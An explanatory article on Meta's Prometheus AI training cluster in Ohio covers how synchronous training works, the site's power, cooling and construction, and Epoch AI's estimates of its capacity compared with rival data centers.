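# Prometheus: Meta's gigawatt-scale AI training cluster in Ohio

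## What is Prometheus, and why train AI on so many chips at once?

Prometheus is a group of linked data centers in New Albany, Ohio, where Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, trains its artificial intelligence (AI) models. A data center is a building full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. The computers in Prometheus contain GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI training. A dedicated network connects the GPUs across buildings, so that one training job can span several buildings. Engineers call this kind of installation a supercluster. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Prometheus in July 2025, and Meta has since used it to train its Muse models.

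*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), published on Meta's engineering blog on October 19, 2026, describes how the company built Prometheus. It reported that the first phase was complete and that hundreds of thousands of GPUs were running in interconnected buildings. Meta plans to reach about 1 million, "all functioning in lockstep". Most of the engineering difficulty comes from keeping the GPUs in lockstep, which is necessary because of the way models learn.

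### How training works

A large language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Meta engineers, considers models that use between 70 billion and 900 billion parameters at a time. The parameters start out random. In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software compares this output with the token that actually came next and calculates, for each parameter, which way a small change would reduce the error, and by how much. The full list of these corrections is called the gradient. The software uses it to adjust every parameter slightly, which completes one step, and then moves on to the next batch of text.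 A large run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and a scoring procedure grades the attempts. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. GPUs spend much of this stage generating attempts, whereas in pre-training they only process text that people have already written. In a history of its infrastructure, Meta described reinforcement learning as one of several kinds of work that were becoming more important relative to pre-training.

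A single GPU has too little memory and speed to train a large model. The parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model fill 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training needs several times more memory for gradients and other stored values. Arnold and Bowman (2025), in *Meta's Catalina Platform (NVL72)*, report that the 72 GPUs in Catalina, one of the computer systems inside Prometheus, have a total of 13.4 terabytes of memory, or about 186 gigabytes each. Speed is the bigger problem. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training this model on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. One H100, a GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022, can sustain roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so it would need about 1,900 years. Running 100,000 H100s in parallel would cut that to about a week if no efficiency were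 lost.

Meta has mostly used such gains for bigger training runs. Meta says that when its engineers turned to language models in 2022, they found that more computing in pre-training gave a better model, and within a few weeks they went from running jobs on 128 GPUs to 2,000 and then 4,000.

### Why one slow machine holds up all the others

Engineers split the work in two ways at once. They spread one copy of the model over a group of GPUs, because no single GPU can hold it, and they run several such copies side by side on different data. Each copy is a data-parallel replica. At the end of a step the replicas pool what they have calculated. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, gives the operation for *N* replicas, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient from replica *i*:

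$$\overline{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} g_i$$

Every replica applies the same average, so the copies stay identical. In synchronous training, no replica starts the next step until all have finished the current one.

Suppose four GPUs each hold a complete copy of a small model. For one parameter, they calculate corrections of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3. All four use the average, 0.2, to adjust the parameter by the same amount. Each GPU normally takes 10 seconds to process its share of the data. If the fourth overheats and takes 15, the other three sit idle for five seconds because they can't calculate the average without its correction. The job then runs at two thirds of its normal speed, although the four GPUs together still have 92% of their normal computing capacity.

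Adding GPUs does not shorten the delay. If one of 100,000 GPUs takes 15 seconds, the step still takes 15 seconds, and the other 99,999 sit idle for a third of it. Engineers call the slow machine a straggler. Real steps take a similar amount of time to the one in this example. Salpekar and colleagues report that a normal step at Meta takes about 20 seconds on average.

If the fourth GPU stops altogether, its term never arrives, so the software can't compute the average and the job halts. Meta notes that when a web server fails while loading somebody's news feed, the software can send the request to another machine. A training job has to go back to a checkpoint, a saved state of the run. If the software saved one at step 100 and the GPU fails at step 160, all four GPUs return to step 100 and repeat sixty steps.

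The more GPUs a job uses, the more often one of them breaks. Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs. They let the healthy replicas continue while the broken one restarts, so one failure doesn't stop the whole job, but the remaining replicas still have to pool their gradients at every step.

### Why electricity sets the limit

A watt is a unit of how fast a device uses energy, and an LED bulb draws about ten watts. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a billion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, compares the power needs of a site of just over one gigawatt to those of a city the size of San Diego.

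Such figures can refer to either IT power or the power of the whole facility. IT power is the electricity that the computing and network equipment draws. The facility total also includes cooling and other building loads, and Epoch AI puts it at 20% to 50% above IT power. A gigawatt of IT power therefore means 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts at the site.

Meta puts the power for the two racks that hold 72 of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, at about 140 kilowatts. That is nearly 2 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other equipment in the racks. A traditional Meta data center building has power in the low tens of megawatts, so a building with 30 megawatts could run about 15,000 of these GPUs. A gigawatt would run about half a million, and the million that Meta plans would need nearly two gigawatts if they all drew this much.

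In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Meta engineers Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) call electric power the most significant bottleneck in AI, ahead of the supply of chips. Their example is a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GPUs, or 1.8 kilowatts each, which agrees well with the figure for the racks. The construction record in New Albany supports their claim about power, though engineers at a company short of power might be expected to make it. According to *Meta Prometheus*, Epoch AI's page of estimates about the site, twelve tent-like buildings at the northern end looked complete on August 31, 2026, but none was operating because Meta had not yet connected them to the gas power plants meant to supply them.

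### Meta's earlier clusters

In 2023, the power available to a single building already limited the size of a cluster. According to Arnold and Bowman, Meta's clusters had about 6,000 GPUs in 2022, and one job used between 128 and 512 of them. Meta says its first AI clusters, which trained the systems that choose posts and videos for its users, had 4,000 GPUs. By 2023 the clusters had between 16,000 and 24,000 GPUs, and a single job could use 16,000. Jobs had grown at least thirtyfold, while clusters had grown about fourfold at most. Many teams had previously shared each cluster, so a broken machine affected only one of them, but now one job could fill most of a cluster.

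Meta built two 24,000-GPU clusters in late 2023, each designed to use all the power available in a data center building. One used InfiniBand networking and the other used RoCE, so that Meta could learn how each behaved at that size. Meta used the clusters to train models such as Llama 3. The largest Llama 3 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 16,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

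The researchers then wanted several times more, which no single building could supply. Meta usually builds five or more identical data centers next to each other. At one such location, it emptied five that were in everyday use and filled them with 129,000 H100s, forming a single cluster. Meta says this took a matter of months. The trade publication Converge Digest reports that Meta moved the existing work elsewhere, dug trenches for new optical fiber, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move the racks. It also says the cluster was the largest AI supercluster in the world when it launched.

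This was the precedent for Prometheus, since it showed that Meta could turn buildings meant for web services into one training machine. Meta could not simply repeat this method at ten times the size, because even a whole group of its traditional buildings has only a small fraction of a gigawatt, according to Meta. For Prometheus, the company added weatherproof tents and space in neighboring data centers owned by other firms.

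### The announcement, and what came after

Zuckerberg announced the plan on July 14, 2025, in posts on Meta's social networks. Bloomberg's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Will Build Gigawatt-Size Data Centers* (2025) reported that Prometheus would be in Ohio and come online in 2026. A second cluster, Hyperion, would grow to as much as 5 gigawatts over several years. Meta would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on these and further sites, according to Reuters' *Meta's Zuckerberg pledges hundreds of billions for AI data centers* (2025).

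Meta was behind its rivals at the time. Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's first AI supercluster will go online next year* (2025) describes the announcement in the context of Llama 4's poor reception among developers that spring and Meta's hiring campaign for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg wanted that group to have more computing power per researcher than any competitor. TechRadar's *Meta unveils new plans for multi-gigawatt datacenter clusters the size of Manhattan* quotes him citing a report by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Meta was on track to be the first AI lab with a supercluster of more than a gigawatt.

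Descriptions of Prometheus have changed since then. In July 2025 Zuckerberg spoke of several "multi-GW clusters", with Prometheus as the first. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), a February blog post, promised one gigawatt when the cluster was complete and mentioned tens of thousands of GPUs. Eight months later the GPU count was given as hundreds of thousands. The difference is partly due to growth, though loose wording may also contribute.

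Lee and colleagues write that New Albany was a conventional data center site running web traffic two years before their post, and that Meta reworked it for AI. That can be true of only part of Prometheus, because Epoch AI's dating shows Meta still clearing land for some of the northern tents in June 2025.

Papers by Meta's engineers are a better source than its blog for how its systems work, because the engineers describe their methods and report awkward results. Salpekar and colleagues, for instance, call the efficiency of ordinary synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs "unacceptable". But the papers cover particular jobs and clusters, all with far fewer GPUs than the million Meta plans for Prometheus.

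Epoch AI, a group outside Meta, has also estimated the size of the site. Its *Methodology* describes how it finds data centers through announcements, news reports and databases, and uses models to estimate their power, computing capacity and cost. For Prometheus, it relied on satellite images, regulatory filings, the visible cooling equipment and an infrared drone video that showed which roof vents were warm. It estimated that the site had 471 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of 536,000 H100s as of August 31, 2026.

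A warm vent is good evidence that a building is running, but it reveals little about what is inside. Epoch AI therefore has to assume a type of chip. It assumes only NVIDIA's B300, whereas Lee and colleagues report two NVIDIA platforms in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* defends the use of imagery, arguing that nobody should rely on permits and company publications alone, though its author had worked on Epoch AI's project and is not impartial. Imagery can't show how often a training run breaks down or how much work it loses, and Meta is the only source for those figures.

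## How large is Prometheus today, and is it a gigawatt yet?

As far as outsiders can tell, Prometheus had not reached a gigawatt of IT power by the start of December 2026. Epoch AI estimates that it had 471 megawatts on August 31 and projected 676 megawatts for the end of November. It projects that Prometheus will pass a gigawatt only in the third quarter of 2028, when it would reach 1,022 megawatts.

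Meta's descriptions are too loose to contradict this. The phrase "gigawatt-scale", which Lee and colleagues use, could as easily describe the finished cluster as the present one, and in February Meta linked the gigawatt figure to the cluster's completion. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, cites Meta as saying that more than 500 megawatts of AI computing is already in place at New Albany. That figure is second-hand but close to the August estimate.

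### Estimating power from the air

Computers turn practically all the electricity they use into heat, so the size of a building's cooling equipment is a good guide to how much computing it can support. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units in satellite images, along with the fans on each one, and measure the fans and the floor space. A statistical model, which they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. A short formula gives the IT power:

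$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling also has to remove. For example, with an overhead of 1.1, a building with 50 chillers that each remove 1.1 megawatts of heat would have 50 megawatts of IT power.

A cooling unit's real capacity can be twice or half the model's prediction, depending on how the operator runs it. The errors were smaller where the analysts had another figure to compare with. There, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although the analysts had tuned the model partly on those same figures. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Prometheus in August, that gives a range of 336 to 659 megawatts, well short of a gigawatt.

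Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI lists the type of cooling at Prometheus as unknown, so its estimate for the site deserves some extra caution.

Cooling equipment also can't show whether a building is running, so the analysts look at construction equipment, cars in the parking lot and the state of the power supply. Their best evidence is an infrared drone video from August 31. It shows six of Meta's tents beside a 200-megawatt gas power plant. Four of the six tents (67%) have warm roof vents, and turbines with 138.8 megawatts of capacity (69%) appear to be running. Both figures suggest that about two-thirds of the tents were running.

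### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Megawatts are a poor measure of computing power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI therefore also counts in H100-equivalents. It adds up the peak speeds of all the chips at a site and divides by the peak speed of one H100, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. These speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in training.

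The analysts assume that Prometheus uses B300 chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to its database, listed 53,100 B300s at another Meta site, in Los Lunas, equal to 134,000 H100s, with 118 megawatts of IT power. Each B300 therefore counts as about 2.5 H100s and needs 2.2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network. At that ratio, the 536,000 H100-equivalents at Prometheus in August would be about 213,000 actual GPUs, which fits Meta's "hundreds of thousands".

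GPUs train at less than their peak speed because they spend part of each step waiting for data. But the factor of 2.5 is close to the training speedup projected for the GB200, the other Blackwell chip in Prometheus. Ardestani and colleagues, who were planning a cluster of GB200s, projected that each would do 2.4 times the work of an H100 in pre-training. Epoch AI also counts the GB200 as 2.5 H100s, so assuming that every chip is a B300 makes little difference to the total.

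### The capacity timeline

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, last updated on October 2, 2026. The figures from November 2026 onward are projections. The third column multiplies IT power by 1.3, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives as a typical ratio of a facility's total power to its computers' power.

| Date | IT power (MW) | Facility power at 1.3 times IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
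|---|---|---|---|
| October 14, 2025 | 76 | 99 | 87,000 |
| January 18, 2026 | 368 | 478 | 419,000 |
| August 31, 2026 | 471 | 612 | 536,000 |
| November 30, 2026 | 676 | 879 | 770,000 |
| January 15, 2027 | 740 | 962 | 843,000 |
| April 15, 2027 | 804 | 1,045 | 916,000 |
| July 14, 2027 | 868 | 1,128 | 989,000 |
| July 1, 2028 | 1,022 | 1,329 | 1,164,000 |

Capacity almost quintupled in three months, reaching 368 megawatts by January 2026 as six buildings came into use. It then stayed at that level for most of the year. Five tents looked structurally complete in May, but the power plant next to them was still under construction. By the end of August, four tents had added 103 megawatts, or about 26 megawatts each.

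The projection for November depends on eight more tents starting up, six of them at a second gas plant. Drone images from September 8 showed that all of that plant's turbines were in place but none were running. On November 27, Prometheus was not on Epoch AI's list of the five largest data centers by IT power, and a Malaysian site was fifth with 473 megawatts. Three days later, Epoch AI ranked Prometheus fourth with 676 megawatts. The new figure matches the old projection and appeared on the projected date, so it probably took effect automatically, without a new observation of the site. The firmest figure is still the 471 megawatts from August.

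Epoch AI's projections for Prometheus have also been too optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site to pass a gigawatt of facility power in May 2026. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported a forecast of more than 1,360 megawatts by late 2026, apparently also for the whole facility. Under the current timeline, the site reaches that size only in 2028.

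In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had 680,000 H100-equivalents on May 18. It now estimates 419,000 for the same day. The old figure was 1.6 times the new one, which is outside the usual margin of 1.4. The analysts had most likely assumed that the finished tents were running. The margin reflects how well they can judge the power of a working building, and it does little to account for the error of counting a building that has no electricity yet.

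One of Epoch AI's revisions may have made its estimate too low. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five older buildings and one tent from Prometheus on April 10, 2026, which cut the projected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. An industry expert had said that the tent was not for AI and that the five buildings were not the ones Meta had filled with 129,000 H100s. But the GB200 cluster that Ardestani and colleagues describe also occupies five of Meta's traditional buildings, and they call it part of a larger 1-gigawatt AI cluster. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, its 83,000 GPUs would come to about 208,000 H100-equivalents, close to the amount Epoch AI removed.

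If these are the same five buildings, the estimates for Prometheus are about 150 megawatts too low, and the true figures would be around 620 megawatts for August and 830 for November. That they are the same is an inference from the number of buildings and the rough match in capacity, and the five in Meta's paper could be somewhere else.

### Which gigawatt?

Meta's gigawatt figure could refer to IT power, the power of the whole facility, or the electricity Meta has contracted to buy. Prometheus has less than a gigawatt of IT power, even counting the five disputed buildings.

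Facility power is closer to a gigawatt. Epoch AI adds 20% to 50% to IT power for cooling and other loads, which brings 676 megawatts to between 811 and 1,014 megawatts. Only the top of that range reaches a gigawatt, and the low end is more plausible for Meta because Epoch AI normally adds 20% for the largest cloud companies. On the published timeline, facility power passes a gigawatt by July 2027 if the overhead is 20%, and by April if it is 30%. If the five disputed buildings belong to Prometheus, the total would already be about a gigawatt.

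Both figures describe capacity, the most power the equipment can draw. According to Epoch AI, data centers use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, a 676-megawatt site would average about 410 to 540 megawatts.

Meta has contracts for far more than a gigawatt of power, but most of it comes from nuclear deals that don't increase what the buildings in New Albany can draw today. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)*, a profile of the power plants at the site, lists two gas plants, rated at 400 megawatts combined, that will supply only Meta under a ten-year agreement. As part of the wider power strategy for Prometheus, it also lists nuclear deals from January 2026 for 2.1 gigawatts from the power company Vistra and 1.2 gigawatts from the reactor developer Oklo. Vistra's reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania already exist, and Oklo's might start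 up around 2030.

In July 2025, Meta promised to bring Prometheus online in 2026. It has kept that promise in the literal sense, since it has trained its Muse models on the first phase. But Zuckerberg also cited the forecast of more than a gigawatt, and many readers must have expected that much to be running in 2026. By IT power, the fairest measure of a computer cluster, Meta looks set to pass a gigawatt more than a year later than they expected.

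### Is there room for a million GPUs?

The million GPUs that Meta plans would not fit in one gigawatt, or even come close, if they were all Blackwells.

The best evidence is Meta's figure of 1.8 kilowatts per GPU, from its 150-megawatt cluster of GB200s. The cluster's five buildings have 60 main switchboards, and Ardestani and colleagues report that Meta has historically assumed 2.5 megawatts of IT power per switchboard, which gives 150 megawatts. The per-GPU figure therefore covers the servers, network and storage but not the buildings' cooling.

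A million such GPUs would need 1.8 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2.3 gigawatts with cooling and other loads at the typical 30%.

SpaceX, a rival, reports similar figures. Its IPO filing, quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, lists one group of 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of power and another of 110,000 GB300s, the next version, with 220 megawatts. That is 1.9 and 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, apparently for the servers alone.

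Epoch AI projects 1,022 megawatts for 2028, enough for about 460,000 GPUs at its figure of 2.2 kilowatts each, or nearly 570,000 at Meta's 1.8. Epoch AI starts from a chip's maximum rated power, whereas Meta caps each GPU's power below that so that it can run more of them. Either way, the projected site could power only about half of the million GPUs.

Meta may intend to build more than Epoch AI has counted. Epoch AI relies on permits and visible construction, and acknowledges that it may not know how far a site will grow before the land is cleared. The five disputed buildings would add only 83,000 GPUs. Newer chips are unlikely to help, because power per GPU has been rising. The H100 draws up to 700 watts and the GB200 up to 1,200, not counting the rest of the server.

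The million may also include GPUs in other places. Lee and colleagues call them "distributed", and the network technology Meta uses for Prometheus can join data centers in different regions. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) lists links between data centers more than 2,000 kilometers apart among the highlights of Meta's past year. But in February Meta described Prometheus as several buildings in a single region.

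Meta may instead be counting in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI projects 1,164,000 of them for 2028, close to the promised million. But Lee and colleagues count physical chips when they describe the hardware, with 36 GPUs in a rack and 72 in a pair of racks, and it would be odd to switch units within one article without saying so.

These explanations are all inferences. The word "distributed" slightly favors the explanation that involves other sites, though a larger campus in New Albany is almost as plausible. The explanation based on units fits the numbers best, but it is the least consistent with Meta's wording.

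### Was Meta the first to a gigawatt?

The forecast Zuckerberg cited came from SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence*, which described Prometheus as a group of linked sites, some owned by Meta and some leased. The firm soon changed its view, estimating in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would have more data center capacity for a single training cluster than Meta by the third quarter of 2025.

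The table shows Epoch AI's ranking at the end of November 2026. SpaceXAI now owns xAI's site, Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

| Data center | Owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
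| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 | 769,000 |

Two rivals have passed a gigawatt of IT power, while Prometheus has not. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that New Carlisle did so on October 19, based on a rule of thumb for how long buildings take to start up after their roofs are finished. Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle but a quarter more computing capacity, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than NVIDIA's latest.

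By facility power, calculated as 1.3 times IT power, other sites also reached a gigawatt before Prometheus. New Carlisle passed it in March 2026, Colossus 2 in June and Abilene at the start of November. Each did so two to four months later than Epoch AI had forecast a year earlier. Prometheus is on course to be about eleven months late, partly because the forecast still included the buildings that the analysts later removed.

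The June version of Epoch AI's records listed Prometheus as the world's largest AI data center by computing capacity in late February 2026 and again in late May. In the later revisions, Prometheus never held the record, because New Carlisle already had 471,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025 and Prometheus had only 419,000 until the summer.

Meta's original claim was about a supercluster, while Epoch AI measures groups of buildings, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network joins them. A rival could therefore have a gigawatt on one campus without being able to use it all for one training job. That would weaken the rival's claim to have been first, but Meta's own site is still below a gigawatt of IT power.

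Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Wisconsin site will have 2,263 megawatts when finished and New Carlisle 1,925, both in 2028. Hyperion, Meta's next cluster, is expected to have 1,632 megawatts that year, about 60% more than Prometheus.

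## How was the site built, cooled and powered so quickly?

Meta gained time on Prometheus mainly by using buildings that were already under way, some of them belonging to other companies. It then added tents, which go up in months, and gas power plants that don't depend on the local grid. Most of the site was not built quickly. At the end of August 2026, six permanent buildings held 78% of its estimated IT power, and work on two had begun in April 2022, more than three years before Zuckerberg announced the cluster. The tents that made the site famous held the rest. They went up faster than the gas plants, so many have stood finished without power.

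### Permanent halls and leased space

For about a decade, Meta built the same kind of data center, a large H-shaped concrete building. measuredai counts five traditional buildings on the main New Albany campus, totaling 2.5 million square feet. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, the first five buildings there took two to three years to build. In an interview quoted in Fast Company's *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers*, Zuckerberg said a concrete building takes four years.

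Lee and colleagues count traditional buildings as part of Prometheus, while Epoch AI leaves out five older ones. Meta designed the traditional halls for web servers. Where a hall has no water pipes for liquid cooling, the company has to attach cooling units to the racks.

Meta replaced its H-shaped building design with one for AI in about 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. The newer halls supply more power per square foot and have water pipes for liquid cooling, but permanent buildings of any design are slow to finish. Land clearing for two permanent buildings, which Epoch AI calls Buildings 1 and 2, began in April 2022, and Building 1 was in use by October 2025, three and a half years later. Meta also announced an expansion of its campus in April 2022, according to Power Magazine, so these are probably Meta's own halls, though it is unclear which design they follow.

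Meta also rents space from QTS and Vantage, companies that build data centers and lease them out. SemiAnalysis found that in the second half of 2024 Meta leased more capacity in advance than any other large cloud company, mostly in Ohio. A QTS building had its roof by June 2025 and was running by January 2026. Epoch AI expects three Vantage buildings to add 64 megawatts each between January and July 2027. Renting lets the tenant skip the early years of a project, because the landlord has already found the land and started building. But Meta has less control over the schedule and has to fit its computers to another company's power and cooling systems.

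### How long does a tent take to build?

Meta calls its tents "rapid deployment structures". They are long rectangular buildings with an aluminum frame, a waterproof fabric cover and a pitched roof, and Meta says they can withstand hurricanes. Factories make the power and cooling equipment as modules, which workers set down beside the tent and connect. Most of the work that slows construction of a normal data center is therefore done off site, while crews are still preparing the ground.

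The most widely quoted build time, three months, appears in the headline of *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers* (Morales, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article from June 5. The figure comes from Cleanview's reading of city permits. Cleanview wrote that Meta "started building" five tents of about 125,000 square feet each between April and June of 2026, and that satellite images showed all five standing. The three months are the period in which work on the tents began, not the time it takes to finish one.

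Cleanview's dates are also doubtful, because Epoch AI's images already showed finished roofs on five northern tents and power or cooling equipment beside five southern ones in January 2026. Cleanview may have meant 2025, which would fit the northern tents, since Meta began clearing land for them around June 1 that year.

Those images show that one of the five northern tents had its roof by October 14, 2025, four and a half months after clearing began, and all five had theirs by January 18, 2026. Three months could be right for the shell alone, but starting up the computers took much longer. The southern tents were structurally complete for more than three months before any images showed them running. Epoch AI expected the northern five to start at the end of November 2026, a year and a half after Meta began clearing the land.

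Dan Rabinovitsj, the Meta vice president who runs hardware engineering for AI, said at a conference in October 2025 that Prometheus was up and running in tents, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025). Epoch AI, however, dates the first running tent to ten months later. Both could be right if Rabinovitsj meant the tent that Epoch AI dropped from its records after an industry expert said it was not for AI. In that case, either the expert was wrong or Rabinovitsj was speaking loosely. The dropped tent is probably why measuredai counts seven tents on the main campus and Epoch AI counts six.

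### What does Meta give up by using tents?

The tents have more computing power per square foot than Meta's traditional halls. A tent with 26 megawatts of IT power and 125,000 square feet has about 200 watts per square foot, compared with 60 for a traditional hall with 30 megawatts and 500,000 square feet. Even if the tents are about 186,000 square feet each, as measuredai's figures imply, they have more than twice the density of the traditional halls.

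To build faster, Meta mainly gave up backup power. Data centers normally have diesel generators that take over when the supply fails, but SemiAnalysis saw none at the tents in July 2025. Data Centre Magazine (2026) also describes the design as trading redundancy for speed. At about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, a tent holds some 12,000 GPUs, and a power cut would stop all of them. If an occasional cut interrupts a training job, Meta has to repeat some work, but people don't lose access to a service they use.

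SemiAnalysis also thought Meta might have to shut down some work on the hottest summer days. The tents then drew power from Meta's substations on the campus, and Meta had to share out a limited supply from the grid. The gas plants have since removed that grid limit for the tents they serve.

How long the tents will last is less certain. Data Centre Magazine calls them temporary housing for computers while Meta builds permanent facilities. The Information notes that similar structures often host sporting events and conventions, and quotes Chris Malone, a former Meta executive, who said that a year earlier it would have been hard to imagine putting "very expensive GPUs in a tent." But Meta's ten-year contract for gas power includes an option to extend it, so the company presumably expects most of the tents to stand into the mid-2030s. By then, it will have replaced the computers inside at least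 once.

Meta accepts these risks because the GPUs are so expensive. Cleanview estimates that each costs about $60,000, so those in one tent would cost around $700 million. Any saving on the building is minor by comparison, and the benefit of a tent is that the GPUs can start running a year or two sooner.

### How does closed-loop liquid cooling work?

The chips in Prometheus produce too much heat for ordinary fans. measuredai gives 2,700 watts for a single circuit board in the GB200 system, about as much as a large electric heater. Water can carry more than 3,000 times as much heat as the same volume of air, so Meta cools the chips with liquid. In a hall with its own water pipes, such a system works in four steps:

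1. Pumps push coolant through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on the chip. The coolant absorbs the chip's heat.
2. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger, where it passes its heat to water in the building's own pipes. Thin metal walls keep the two liquids apart.
3. The building's water carries the heat outdoors, where fans blow air across the pipes. On hot days a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, cools the water further.
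4. The cooled water returns to the heat exchanger, and the cooled coolant returns to the chips.

The amount of water that has to circulate depends on how much it warms up on the way:

$$\text{flow} = \frac{\text{heat}}{c \times \Delta T}$$

Here *c* is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius, about 4,186 joules, and Δ*T* is the rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 degrees, a 26-megawatt tent needs about 620 kilograms, or 620 liters, of water every second. The loop reuses the same water and needs only small top-ups.

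Many data centers remove heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower. This takes less electricity than chillers, but each kilogram of water removes only about 2.4 million joules as it evaporates. A 26-megawatt tent cooled this way would lose about 11 liters of water a second, or 940,000 liters (250,000 gallons) a day.

A data center that cools its chips with a closed loop can still use a lot of water if it gets rid of the heat through cooling towers. Google's campus across the road from Meta's combines liquid cooling for the chips with rooftop towers, and measuredai says it uses by far the most water of Google's Ohio campuses. Lee and colleagues say that closed-loop liquid cooling helps Prometheus "operate efficiently", which could mean efficient use of electricity, water or both. Epoch AI's analysts have identified chillers at one of the Vantage buildings, but not the type of cooling for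 the site as a whole.

The latest water figure for Meta's New Albany site dates from 2024, when almost none of Prometheus was running. That year the site withdrew 86 million liters of water and used 521,217 megawatt-hours of electricity, or about 0.16 liters per kilowatt-hour. Removing all the heat by evaporation would have taken about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, so the older halls were already using little water. If Prometheus uses dry cooling throughout, the rate should be even lower.

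The local water supply does not seem strained. New Albany buys its water from the city of Columbus and has contracted for 16 million gallons a day to serve the county's part of the business park. By April 2026, New Albany's data centers together used about 8 million gallons on peak days, according to measuredai. Each company's contract also caps its water use.

### Why didn't Meta wait for the grid?

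AEP Ohio, the local electric utility, could not connect new data centers as fast as companies wanted to build them. measuredai reports that data centers in central Ohio drew about 100 megawatts in 2020 and 600 in 2024, and that the utility expects 5,000 by 2030. AEP Ohio had imposed a moratorium on new data center connections, and the state's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio, did not tell it to lift the moratorium until July 2025 (*PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff*, 2025). Expanding the grid will take longer, since a $1.2 billion project to add about 300 miles of high-voltage lines has a target date of June 2030.

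Building a power plant and connecting it to the grid would also have been slow. PJM, which runs the grid for Ohio, 12 other states and the District of Columbia, studies each new plant before it can connect. Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, give 7.4 years as the typical permitting time for a gas project in PJM's area. They add that no gas plant above 100 megawatts that joined PJM's connection queue since 2018 had started up by early 2026. Both campaign for off-grid power, but their claim about the queue is easy to check.

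Meta therefore arranged for power plants in New Albany that have no connection to the grid, so it did not need PJM's approval for them. Engineers call such plants "behind the meter" because their power does not pass through the utility's meter, though behind-the-meter plants usually serve a site that also has a grid connection. A 2025 state law, House Bill 15, helped by exempting plants that serve a single large customer from regulation as public utilities.

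### The gas plants

The Williams Companies, an Oklahoma gas pipeline operator, builds and runs the plants through its subsidiary Will-Power OH. Sidecat, a Meta affiliate, takes all the electricity. The first two plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, deliver up to 200 megawatts each from sites of about 20 acres. Power Magazine puts their combined cost at about $1.6 billion, or $4,000 per kilowatt. Investors led by Blackstone have since agreed to put $5.34 billion into five Williams projects, including these two, for a 49% share, according to Davis Polk's *Williams $5.34 billion investment in Power Innovation JV from Blackstone*.

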